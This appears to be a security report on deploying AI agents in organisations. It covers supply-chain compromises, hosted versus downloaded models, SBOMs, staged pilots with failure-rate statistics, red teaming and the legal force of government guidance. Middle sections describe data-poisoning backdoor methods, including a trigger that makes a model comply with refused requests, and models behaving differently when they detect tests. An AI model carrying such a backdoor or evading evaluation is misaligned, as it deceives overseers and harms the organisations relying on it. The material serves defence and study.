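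As the May campaign suggests, compromises are often linked. Attackers who steal keys from one package's users can use them to alter the packages those users publish, and PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields more credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traced the March campaign from the security scanner Trivy on 19 March to packages on npm, then to a second security scanner, then to LiteLLM and, on 27 March, to the package telnyx. On ClawHub, one campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Tools may also depend on the same package even if none of their descriptions mention it.

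Links like these make components more likely to be compromised together. In the extreme case, all 20 components rely on one package, and a compromise of that package is the only danger. The chance of any compromise in a year is then 1%, compared with 18% for independent components, but a compromise affects all 20 at once. The average number of compromised components is 0.2 a year in both cases. A company that keeps a second email tool as a backup gets little benefit if both tools rely on the same package.

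The more often an organisation installs software, the more likely it is to install a compromised version. The March versions were also available for only about two and a half hours. A company that installed the latest LiteLLM once that week, at a random time, had about a 1.5% chance of getting a harmful version (2.5 hours out of 168). A company whose agents downloaded the latest version every few minutes, at the start of each task, was almost certain to get a harmful one. Its agents should instead start from a prepared environment that already contains the approved packages, and have no network access to the public registries.

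## Third-party models and component inventories

An organisation can pin a software package and compare its code with the next version, but it cannot learn much by comparing two versions of a model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can predict from reading them how the model will handle a particular invoice. Buyers have rarely seen the training data, and if the model runs on the supplier's computers, they may not know when it changes.

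ASD's advice on these dependencies is in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (the "supply-chain guidance"). ASD's cyber security centre published the first version in October 2025 (ASD's ACSC, 2025), and seven partner agencies joined it for an expanded edition in March 2026. The agencies cover AI in general and tell readers to look for separate advice on agents.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

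With a hosted model, the harness sends the agent's input to the supplier, whose computers run the model and return its output. An organisation can instead download a model's weights and run the model on its own machines.

| Question | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model change without the organisation's consent? | Yes | No |
| What happens if the supplier withdraws it? | The agent stops working | The copy still works, but nobody may fix its faults |
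| Where does the agent's input go? | To the supplier, at every step | To the organisation's own machines |
| Can the organisation check that it has the approved file? | No | Yes, with a hash |
| Can the model file infect the organisation's computers? | No, the supplier loads it | Yes |
| Could training have left a hidden trigger? | Yes | Yes |

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent's model releases an update that is better at most tasks but more likely to treat "please deal with this invoice" as permission to pay it. The company would see no change in its harness, tools or permissions. Using a dated version that the supplier keeps fixed would prevent this, but the company can stay on that version, or roll back to an earlier one, only while the supplier still runs it.

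Hosted services also fail. If one model call in 1,000 fails, and failures are independent, a task with 100 calls has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of at least one failure. The harness can safely repeat a failed call because no tool has acted on it yet. A long outage is harder to handle because it can leave a task half done, and the accounts department then needs a way to finish it by hand.

Downloaded weights don't change or disappear, but the file can be dangerous. Some formats can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when someone loads the model. The agencies' supply-chain guidance cites 2025 research that found malicious files still reaching popular sharing platforms undetected by security checks. It recommends formats that hold only weights, which rarely have significant drawbacks. Malware can also be hidden in pieces within the weights themselves, where antivirus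 software may not scan, so it is sensible to load a new model first in a sandbox with no access to company systems.

Running a model locally also gives the organisation another set of servers to patch and protect. A small company without staff to do that may be safer with a hosted model, provided it can tolerate the supplier's changes.

### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Developers collect much of a model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker places text in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

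The trigger for a backdoored model could reach an agent in an invoice, just as an injected instruction could. A filter or a careful reader has some chance of spotting an injected instruction, because the attacker has to write out what they want, but may miss a trigger that is only a meaningless string of characters.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a percentage of a model's training data. If so, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. The team came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned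 document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison in the largest model's data came to

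250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%

An earlier study assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would take far more work to write than 250.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on chosen examples. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack needed roughly as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000.

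These results leave a large gap between the experiments and a poisoned agent:

- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the number of documents might change at greater sizes.
- The behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues left it to later work to test backdoors that make an agent take a malicious action, which may need more poison.
- The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.
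- They assumed that the attacker's documents would reach the training data. In practice, a developer's filters might remove some.

Later papers' claims that backdoors survive further training need careful reading. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as showing that such behaviours persist through later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this. The same paper points out that this research had measured only what chatbots write, not what agents do. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites experiments in which backdoors outlasted safety training, but Souly and colleagues note that the researchers had not planted those backdoors during pretraining.

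There is also evidence that testing each stage separately can underestimate the risk. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that poisoned the data at two later stages of training. In one set-up, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor. An attacker would have to gain access to both stages, which is much harder than publishing a web page.

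In the supply-chain guidance, the agencies say that attackers are already poisoning training data, but they name no affected model. A company choosing a model today therefore has good reason to think a backdoor is possible but can't estimate how likely it is. The company can't filter the supplier's training data. If it has the weights, it can fine-tune or prune them, which may disrupt tampering but often makes the model perform worse. It can also run two models on the same input and investigate where they disagree, at roughly twice the cost. Limits enforced outside the model are more dependable, because they still apply when a backdoor trigger, an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake makes the model misbehave.

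### What a bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. In the joint guidance, ASD and its partners refer buyers of agents to the draft minimum elements for an SBOM that CISA issued in August 2025. CISA published the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July with 17 partner agencies, and buyers should now ask for SBOMs that meet it.

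It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when and with which software. The other eight describe each component:

- its name, version and producer;
- an identifier for looking it up in vulnerability databases;
- its licence;
- its dependency relationships with other components;
- its hash, and the method used to calculate the hash.

The 2021 edition covered only a program's direct dependencies, but the new one also covers the components within those dependencies. Whoever compiles the list must also mark each missing detail as either unknown or withheld. Buyers can treat the two differently, because a supplier that withholds a component's name knows what the component is.

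CISA added no fields specific to AI. The cyber-security agencies of the G7 countries had already proposed some in May (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Their document has 50 elements in seven groups, including how a model was trained, where its datasets came from, how data moves between components and which security controls are in place. The elements are voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect.

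A much shortened inventory for the invoice agent might look like this. The entries are illustrative, but LiteLLM 1.107.0 is the real release that attackers tampered with in October.

| Part | Component and version | Producer | Needed by | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hosted model, version of 1 September | Model supplier | Harness | Unknown |
| Harness | Agent framework 4.2 | Software vendor | Invoice agent | Recorded |
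| Tool | Invoice search 1.3 | The company | Harness | Recorded |
| Tool | Email tool 2.0 | Software vendor | Harness | Recorded |
| Package | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | BerriAI | Harness | Recorded |
| Data source | Invoice database | The company | Invoice search | Not applicable |
| Connected service | Mail service | Mail provider | Email tool | Unknown |

The company never receives the model file, so it doesn't know the file's hash, and the G7 group tells inventory authors to state that the hash is unknown. This makes the model, which influences the agent's behaviour more than any other component, one of the hardest to identify exactly. CISA acknowledges a related problem with hosted software, which changes so often that issuing a new inventory for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

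The company should add two columns that neither document requires, one for the credentials each component can reach and one for the employee responsible for it. The G7 group considered including an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, which it thought could help in judging the damage from a compromise. It decided against this partly because countries may handle the matter differently.

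### The day a component turns out to be compromised

When news of the harmful LiteLLM release broke, a company with good inventories could have responded as follows.

1. Staff search every inventory for LiteLLM 1.107.0. They find it in the invoice agent, although nobody in accounts has heard of the package, because it came with the harness.
2. They compare the recorded hash with that of the harmful release, to confirm that the agent has the same code.
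3. They isolate the agent and revoke every credential the package could have read, using the extra column.
4. They check suppliers' security advisories, which may show that some other product on the list contains the package but isn't at risk.

If the company had 40 agents and needed half an hour to examine each by hand, checking them all would take 20 hours of work, while searching the inventories would take minutes. The October attacker was testing stolen credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster, though it gives no figures.

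A search that finds nothing should let the company stop worrying, but only if the inventories are complete. They won't include a package that an agent downloads during a task. They also won't show that the mail provider uses LiteLLM on its own servers, unless the provider shares its list.

A current inventory can also miss a past compromise. The harmful release was on PyPI for less than two hours. If an agent installed it in that time and updated the next morning, its inventory would no longer list the release, but the attacker would still have the agent's keys. The company should therefore keep dated copies of old inventories and search those as well.

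### Why an inventory cannot predict behaviour

An inventory identifies a model but does not describe what the model will do. Two companies' invoice agents could have identical inventories but different instructions, so that one pays only after checking a delivery record and the other pays any overdue invoice.

A matching hash shows only that the company has the file it approved, so a model that was poisoned before approval will still pass the check. The agencies warn in the supply-chain guidance that hash checks on training data have a similar limit, because they verify data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication. An inventory entry for a dataset could correctly record the origin and hash of billions of words of web text that include 250 documents planted by an attacker.

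The G7 elements come closest to describing a model's behaviour in their entry for security metrics, such as a benchmark score for resistance to manipulation. Such a score can help a company choose between models, but it only shows how a model did on tests that someone else chose, without the company's tools, permissions and documents. The company has to test the agent in the company's own setting to learn how it behaves there.

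### What to ask suppliers

The most useful contract term for a hosted model is advance notice of changes, with a period when both the old and new versions run. The agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of approved model versions and to test each new version before using it. That testing is impossible if the supplier withdraws the old version on the day it releases the new one. Notice should also cover changes to the supplier's filters and standing instructions, since these can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model's weights stay the same.

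The number of tests matters. If an update makes the agent fail on one request in 100, the chance that 300 independent test requests reveal at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If a failure occurs on one request in 1,000, the same 300 tests have only a 26% chance of revealing it, and the company would need about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. It should therefore concentrate its tests on payments, deletions and other actions where a rare failure would do serious harm. No realistic number of tests is likely to uncover a hidden trigger. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even phrases that closely resembled the trigger seldom set off the backdoor. After a major change, the company may need to repeat its pilot even if the tests pass.

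Incident reporting should cover the supplier's own suppliers. In the supply-chain guidance, the agencies want the supplier and its suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them. The contract should also specify what a report contains. Salesloft's first notice left out the theft, so it gave customers no reason to look for stolen data. A useful report would identify what the attacker reached and during which hours, and list the credentials customers should revoke.

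A company should ask whether the supplier stores the agent's inputs, for how long and in which country, who can read them, and whether the supplier trains models on them. These questions apply to the invoices and emails in the model's input as well as to the clerk's requests. The agencies suggest restricting the use of customers' data for training.

They also suggest audit rights, continuity requirements and a written division of responsibilities. For continuity, the company needs to be able to leave the supplier, with enough notice before a model is withdrawn, a copy of its logs, and deletion of its data afterwards. It should keep its instructions, tool descriptions and test requests in its own files. A second supplier's model is a credible replacement only if the agent has already passed the tests with it, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

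Many customers are too small to negotiate and will have to accept the supplier's standard terms. A company that can't get notice of changes could run the same test requests every week and compare the results. The agent could still run on a new model for up to a week before the company noticed, so the company should use it only for work in which a week of mistakes would be easy to correct.

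## Bounded pilots and staged rollout

Suppose a large retailer receives 50,000 emails a month from suppliers with unpaid invoices and wants an AI agent to answer them. Following the NCSC's May post, as reprinted in New Business, the retailer would first ask whether it could simplify the process, remove it or automate it in a less risky way.

If 30,000 of the emails only ask for a payment date, the retailer could prevent many of them by printing that date on the receipt it already sends for each invoice. A web page where suppliers look up their own invoices could deal with most of the rest. Neither solution needs a model, so no supplier could manipulate it with hidden text. The other 20,000 emails concern invoices on hold because a document is missing. Suppliers describe these problems in their own words, which fixed rules would handle badly.

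ASD and its partners see agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but conventional programs are usually good at such tasks too. That leaves agents a fairly narrow range of work that is too varied for fixed rules but simple enough for staff to check. One reasonable candidate is working out which document is missing and telling the supplier what to send.

### What makes a pilot bounded

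The NCSC recommends "tightly bounded pilots" on clearly defined tasks but doesn't define the term. A useful definition is a first deployment with a defined task, limited access, a limited duration, and conditions, written in advance, for expanding or stopping it. Several deployments that companies call pilots lack at least one of these.

| | Real work? | Limited access? | End date? | Conditions set in advance? |
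|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | No, the seller chooses the examples | Varies | Yes | No |
| Sandbox test | No, it uses test data | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Small launch without limits | Yes | Often not | No | No |
| Bounded pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A demonstration shows that the agent can do the task at least once. A sandbox test can include cases too dangerous to try on live systems, and the agencies want organisations to run one before production. A pilot comes after both and shows how the agent handles real emails from suppliers.

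A small launch with no end date is easy to mistake for a pilot. If five clerks start using an agent this way, they may depend on it six months later even though nobody decided to keep it. In a bounded pilot, the agent's credentials expire on the last day, so the agent stops working unless someone decides to continue.

### Four stages for one agent

ASD and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually increases an agent's access and autonomy. They set no durations or thresholds, so the figures below are illustrative. A reply is wrong if it asks for the wrong document or reveals another supplier's data.

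| Stage | Access | Duration | Measures | Advance if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read emails from 200 suppliers, and their invoices | Two weeks, 300 emails | Correct answers, records opened | At least 290 answers are correct | It opens records unrelated to the email (stop the pilot) |
| Drafting | Also save drafts, which clerks edit and send | Four weeks, 300 drafts | Factual corrections, clerks' time | At most three drafts need correcting, and clerks save time | A draft contains another supplier's data |
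| Acting with approval | Also send replies, once a clerk approves each one | Six weeks, 300 replies | Wrong replies, planted errors that clerks catch | No wrong replies, and clerks catch 18 of 20 planted errors | A reply goes out without approval |
| Acting alone within limits | Send 30 replies a day, in office hours, to recorded addresses | Three months, then a new decision | Wrong replies, complaints | The record supports a higher daily limit | It reveals another supplier's data, or sends more than six wrong replies in a month |

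In the drafting stage, a clerk reads each reply and sends it herself, and the agent has no permission to send anything. When the agent acts with approval, she still reads each reply, so the two stages may look the same to her. But the agent now has permission to send, so a fault in the harness could let a reply go out before she has read it.

The planted errors test the clerks. Without them, a clean record could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the clerks approved everything unread. The harness should discard a planted reply if a clerk approves it, so that no supplier receives it. Wrong replies that clerks refuse still count against the agent, because nobody will be there to refuse them in the last stage.

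Each stage needs a minimum length as well as a minimum number of emails. The retailer receives 300 emails in less than a day, but a single day would miss the rush at the end of the month. The retailer should instead sample emails at random over the whole period.

The agencies want mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk ones by itself. A person should therefore decide each time whether the agent advances, although software can return it to lower-risk tasks automatically. The agencies also suggest reputation or trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally. Letting a high score unlock new rights would be risky, because an agent could earn that score on easy emails and then receive access it was never tested with.

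Moving an agent back to an earlier stage means withdrawing access as well as autonomy. If the agent returns to drafting, the retailer should revoke the agent's permission to send email. Some tasks should never reach the last stage. The retailer might let the agent ask for missing documents by itself but always require approval and a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

### What a clean pilot shows

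Suppose the agent completes the approval stage with no wrong replies in 300. The previous section's calculation for test requests, run in reverse, gives the highest failure rate p that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence, if the runs are independent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If the true rate were higher than 1%, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot can't show that. At 20,000 emails a month, a 1% rate would mean 200 wrong replies. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit.

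| Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a month at 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

To be confident of no more than one failure a month, the retailer would need 60,000 clean runs, which is three months' work at full volume. No short pilot can provide that evidence. The retailer can instead limit the number of emails the agent handles until it has more:

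runs allowed per month = tolerable failures per month × clean runs so far ÷ 3

If the retailer can tolerate six wrong replies a month, then after 300 clean runs it can let the agent send 600 replies in the first month, or 30 on each of 20 working days. If those are also clean, the total is 900 clean runs, and the agent can send 1,800 replies in the second month. If every reply stays clean, the limit rises to 5,400 in the third month and 16,200 in the fourth, and the agent can handle all 20,000 in the fifth. But a run counts as clean only if somebody has checked it, so the limit has to rise more slowly once staff can check only a sample.

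Requiring no failures at all in 300 runs would also reject some good agents. An agent that averages one mistake in every 300 runs has only about a 37% chance of passing. One failure raises the highest failure rate compatible with the results from 1% to about 1.6%, so the retailer could reasonably extend the pilot instead of abandoning it if the mistake was minor. If the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions after the mistake, it should restart the count.

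These figures assume that clerks notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 runs with no noticed failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 2%, or 400 wrong replies a month. In Anthropic's test of human approval, the testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate, the failure rate could be as high as about 7%.

The runs may not be independent either. If the 300 emails come from 30 suppliers who each send the same form ten times, the pilot has tested little more than 30 cases. The table's row for 30 runs would then be a better guide than its row for 300.

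### Attackers look for the rare case

The calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker tries to cause them. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes the agent reveal another supplier's prices. A random sample of 300 emails has about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can put it in every email, which raises the failure rate for those emails from 0.01% to 100%. The pilot might also contain no attacks, and a clean record would then be no evidence that the agent can resist them.

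The agencies' main recommendation for testing agents is red teaming, in which people play the attacker. They advise basing the scenarios on a threat model and including edge cases that are unlikely to have appeared in the AI model's training data. They also suggest collecting many responses to the same prompt, since a single response may not show everything an agent can do. After deployment, they recommend continuing red teaming alongside penetration tests.

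When a red team finds a weakness, the retailer can fix it, but a test that finds nothing shows only that these testers failed in the time they had, not how often other attackers would fail. The agencies admit that evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments. They say the resulting gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This is a strong reason to keep the daily cap and the list of recorded addresses even after a perfect pilot.

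### Models may behave differently in tests

A pilot has an advantage over a laboratory test because the emails are real, so the model has fewer signs that it is being evaluated, but some remain. For example, the agent's instructions may mention a pilot, or every reply may wait for approval. If the model's behaviour depends on these signs, it may change when the retailer removes them at the start of the last stage.

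The agencies advise evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and under different conditions, such as at different times and with or without other agents present. The retailer could keep the word "pilot" out of the agent's instructions and give the same emails to two copies of the agent, one with a visible approval step and one without. A sandbox would intercept the replies from both. If the copy without the approval step opens more records or writes to different addresses, results from the approval stage are a poor guide to how the agent will behave in the last stage.

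Even if the two copies behave alike, they could differ under conditions that nobody thought to test. The agencies therefore also recommend monitoring live behaviour and comparing it with an approved baseline. Monitoring can detect a change only after the agent has begun to behave differently, so the retailer still has to limit what the agent can do in the meantime.

### Old results go stale

A pilot tests one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The retailer might later give the agent a tool that lists every supplier's invoices, or the model's supplier might release a new version, as the previous section described. The 300 clean runs would then come from an agent the retailer no longer uses. Results can also become outdated without any change to the agent, for instance if suppliers start using agents to write their emails.

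Here the agencies rely on continuous evaluation and rollback. An organisation keeps testing the agent and uses the results to decide whether to expand its scope, reduce it or return to an earlier version. Rollback works only if an earlier version is still available, and it can't recall emails already sent.

The agencies don't say how much testing each change requires. If the retailer repeated the six-week approval stage for every new model, and a new one arrived every eight weeks, the agent would act alone for only two weeks in eight. If it repeated nothing, it would be relying on evidence about a different model. One compromise is to match the retest to the change:

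- For a reworded instruction, rerun a stored set of test emails.
- For a new model, rerun the test emails and red-team exercises, then require approval for a fresh sample of replies.
- For a new tool or permission, go back to approval for every task that could use it.

Even a reworded instruction can have unexpected effects, so this compromise carries some risk, but it keeps the agent available most of the time.

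### "Only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

The introduction to the joint guidance limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but it also states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. If the limit applied to whole sectors, many existing agents would already break it.

The two statements fit together better if the rule applies to tasks. A power company could then use an agent to summarise maintenance manuals, a low-risk task in a critical sector, but not to disconnect part of the grid. This reading doesn't fit the phrase "mission-critical" well, because a task that supports a mission-critical capability is hard to call low-risk. The agencies also recommend that several agents and a person approve "high stakes" actions, a control that would seldom be necessary if everyone followed the rule.

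The rule may instead be a starting point. The agencies write "only" in the introduction, but in the conclusion they tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, and to expect unexpected behaviour until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The NCSC similarly talks of building confidence before expanding an agent's scope. On this reading, an organisation may eventually move to riskier work, but the agencies have not said what evidence would justify it. Anyone deciding today should treat the rule as a limit, because the agencies regard the evaluation methods as immature.

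The word "non-sensitive" is hard to apply even in an ordinary office. The retailer's invoices contain prices and bank details, so on a strict reading its agent already breaks the rule. The retailer could comply more closely by having the database return only the list of missing documents. The emails would still be a problem, because suppliers can write anything in them.

The UK government's own plans also challenge the rule about low-risk tasks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system that would use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. The Record quotes the NCSC's concern that traditional defences could be overwhelmed and the advantage could shift to attackers. Refusing to use agents therefore also carries a risk, which the rule does not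 account for.

### Ranking actions by risk

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), its September advice for security teams, offers a more detailed way to decide what counts as low-risk. In it, Dave Chismon argues that attackers mostly face technical problems. An attacking agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or fails. A defending agent often has no such signal, and it works on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Its examples are a patch that takes down the VPN a company's staff use to connect remotely, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function.

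The method's criteria for assessing an action are its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table gives illustrative ratings for three actions, based on one reading of these criteria.

| | Summarise threat reports for an analyst | Block one outside address | Patch the VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One reader | Everyone who connects from that address | Every remote worker |
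| Impact if wrong | A missed warning | A customer loses access | Remote work stops |
| Criticality | Low | Depends on the customer | High |
| Predictability | Moderate | Low, unless staff know who uses the address | Fairly high after testing |
| Reversibility | High, the analyst can read the originals | High, staff can remove the block | High, unless the repair team also needs the VPN |

Chismon gives summarising threat reports as an example of a low-risk place to start. The ratings for the other two actions depend on facts the agent may not have, such as who connects from the address.

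A company that turns the criteria into scores should not average them. Suppose an agent proposes disabling an account that looks unused but runs the payroll. On a scale where 5 is the riskiest, the action might score 1 for reach, 5 for impact, 5 for criticality, 2 for predictability and 1 for reversibility. The average of 2.8 looks moderate, even though the action could stop staff from being paid that month. Using the highest score as the overall rating avoids this problem but sends more actions to a person.

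The scores also depend on what the company believes about its systems, and an account that looks unused would probably receive low scores for impact and criticality. ITPro reports that Chismon wants researchers to answer questions including whether AI could examine a program and establish every network connection it could ever make. With that proof, an agent could safely block all other connections, but until then the label "low-risk" remains an estimate.

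Organisations could use such estimates to approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs proposes in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. Each system would first need a clear owner, and staff would need to have tested how to undo the action. A person would still have to approve changes with broad or uncertain effects. This would reduce approval requests, but a mistake in defining a class would affect every action in it.

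Chismon says agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on. The NCSC still held this view on 24 November, when it advised organisations on defending against automated attack tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC expects agents to become the best defence in time, but wants organisations to put basic security first while agentic defence programmes mature.

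### A pilot in nine government organisations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot of AI in cyber defence. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly and used advanced models to look for vulnerabilities in the government's public code.

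The teams built their own tools. One ran each project through six agent stages, each checking and challenging the one before. A team member then checked every line and decided what to escalate. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had models investigate the results. A third wrote reusable instructions based on an earlier audit of hundreds of services.

The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding before staff costs. The organisations have fixed all of the critical findings. One involved an automated process that ran text from an outsider's comment with the project's own privileges, which is much like the confused deputy problem in agents.

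Staff already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place. The centre gives no false-positive rate, no total for staff time and no comparison with the same teams using only conventional scanners. These gaps matter because agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, according to the centre. A pilot that counts only findings could make an agent look efficient while reviewers fall behind.

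The pilot had a clear task, a limited duration and data that was already public, so it meets most of the definition of a bounded pilot. The centre does not mention setting conditions in advance for expanding or stopping it. People still decided what to escalate and fix, so the results support using agents to read and suggest, but provide little evidence about agents that change systems by themselves. The centre also reports no measure of how often an agent exceeded its task.

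The centre says the best results came from giving models narrow roles within a structured process, and that the choice of model mattered less. If that holds elsewhere, a company with a disappointing pilot may gain more from redesigning it than from buying a more powerful model.

The government has since said that two pilot schemes have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Like the earlier figure of 407, this total does not show how much checking the work required or what the agents got wrong.

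The centre's second phase will add more departments, more models and private code. Public code had been checked before it was published, so the teams could send it to model providers with little further review. Private code may contain passwords or details of systems that attackers don't know about. The first phase is good evidence that the method finds vulnerabilities, but it did not test whether the teams could keep private code safe.

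## What force the guidance has and how countries differ

An organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring the joint guidance. If it ran its invoice agent under the finance manager's account and skipped the pilot, none of the six agencies could fine it merely for disregarding their advice. But a recommendation becomes compulsory if a government orders its departments to follow it or a customer writes it into a contract.

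### Advice, standards, contracts and law

The recommendation that each agent should have its own identity could reach a company in any of four forms.

| Form | Who sets it | Example | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A government agency | The joint guidance | Nothing follows directly |
| Standard | A standards body or agency | A written control that an assessor can check | It may fail an assessment |
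| Contract term | A customer | A clause in the contract for an invoice agent | The customer may claim damages or end the contract |
| Law | A parliament or regulator | A duty on operators of power networks | It may face a fine or an order |

The agencies' wording sometimes sounds stronger than advice. In the conclusion to the joint guidance, quoted by ASIS International, they call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". This is their judgement of what an organisation needs before it deploys an agent, and it creates no legal duty.

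Insurers and courts can give advice some force too. An insurer might ask on its application form whether each agent has its own credentials, and a company that answered falsely could later lose its cover. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Advice from six national agencies would be evidence of what a careful company should have known, but the court could still decide that a recommended precaution was unnecessary, or that following the advice was not enough.

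Some US courts weigh care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose separate credentials for an agent cost £500 a year and would remove a 1% annual chance of losing £100,000. The expected loss is £1,000 a year, so on this test the company should have paid for them. The joint guidance would make it hard for the company to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. But a claimant would need other evidence for the 1% figure, because the agencies' scenarios don't show how often such failures happen.

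### How Australia turns advice into a requirement

Australia has a well-documented way of making security advice binding. Its Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sets the security rules for government bodies. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Security of government business*, the responsible minister directed the heads of non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include most departments and agencies, to comply with the framework in November 2024. For government-owned companies and corporate entities, the framework is recommended as better practice but not required, according to the department's *Entities that must follow the PSPF*.

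Documents issued under the framework differ in force, and press coverage can obscure the difference. In May 2026, iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* described a new policy advisory, 001-2026, as mandatory for government entities. The Department of Home Affairs, which runs the framework, calls such advisories "guidance products" in *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*. Its notice of the new advisory, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), describes it as whole-of-government advice.

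The most likely explanation is that the advisory points to duties that already existed. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, the advisory tells entities to prioritise compliance with the framework and with two sets of measures from ASD, the *Information security manual* and the Essential Eight, a short list of basic protections. Departments must meet the framework's requirements whether or not an advisory mentions them. The advisory is mainly about attackers who use the most advanced AI, and neither the notice nor the press accounts suggest that the advisory makes the joint guidance compulsory.

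The clearly binding instrument is a Direction, which the head of Home Affairs issues to manage a particular risk. Every entity under the framework must obey it. A Direction of February 2025 required entities to remove all products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and prevent new installations. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* also lists restrictions on TikTok and Kaspersky software, but in late August 2026 it listed none on AI agents. A Direction could, for example, forbid departments to run agents under staff accounts.

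Without one, advice on agents reaches departments mainly through ASD's manual. ASD states in Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the Information security manual* (2026) that nobody has to follow the manual by law unless legislation or a lawful direction compels them. The framework provides much of that compulsion for departments. A department that wanted an invoice agent would go through roughly these steps:

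1. The department puts the agent through the authorisation process for technology systems. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, a law firm's guide to the framework's 2025 release, says that this applies to AI whether the department or an outside company hosts it.
2. Staff select controls from the manual, adapt them to the agent and document how they will put them in place. The authorising officer, normally the chief information security officer, approves the selection.
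3. An assessor checks that the controls work as intended.
4. The authorising officer accepts the remaining risk, refuses it, or allows the agent with restrictions.

An authorising officer can limit the system's functions and set an expiry date, which is very close to imposing a bounded pilot. After a major change to the system, the department may have to repeat the assessment, and the officer can withdraw permission.

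These steps hold a department to a process more strictly than to any single control. Staff may adapt a control to their own system, and an officer may accept a risk that the agencies would not. That flexibility suits a technology with few settled rules, but the outcome then depends on whether the officer understands agents.

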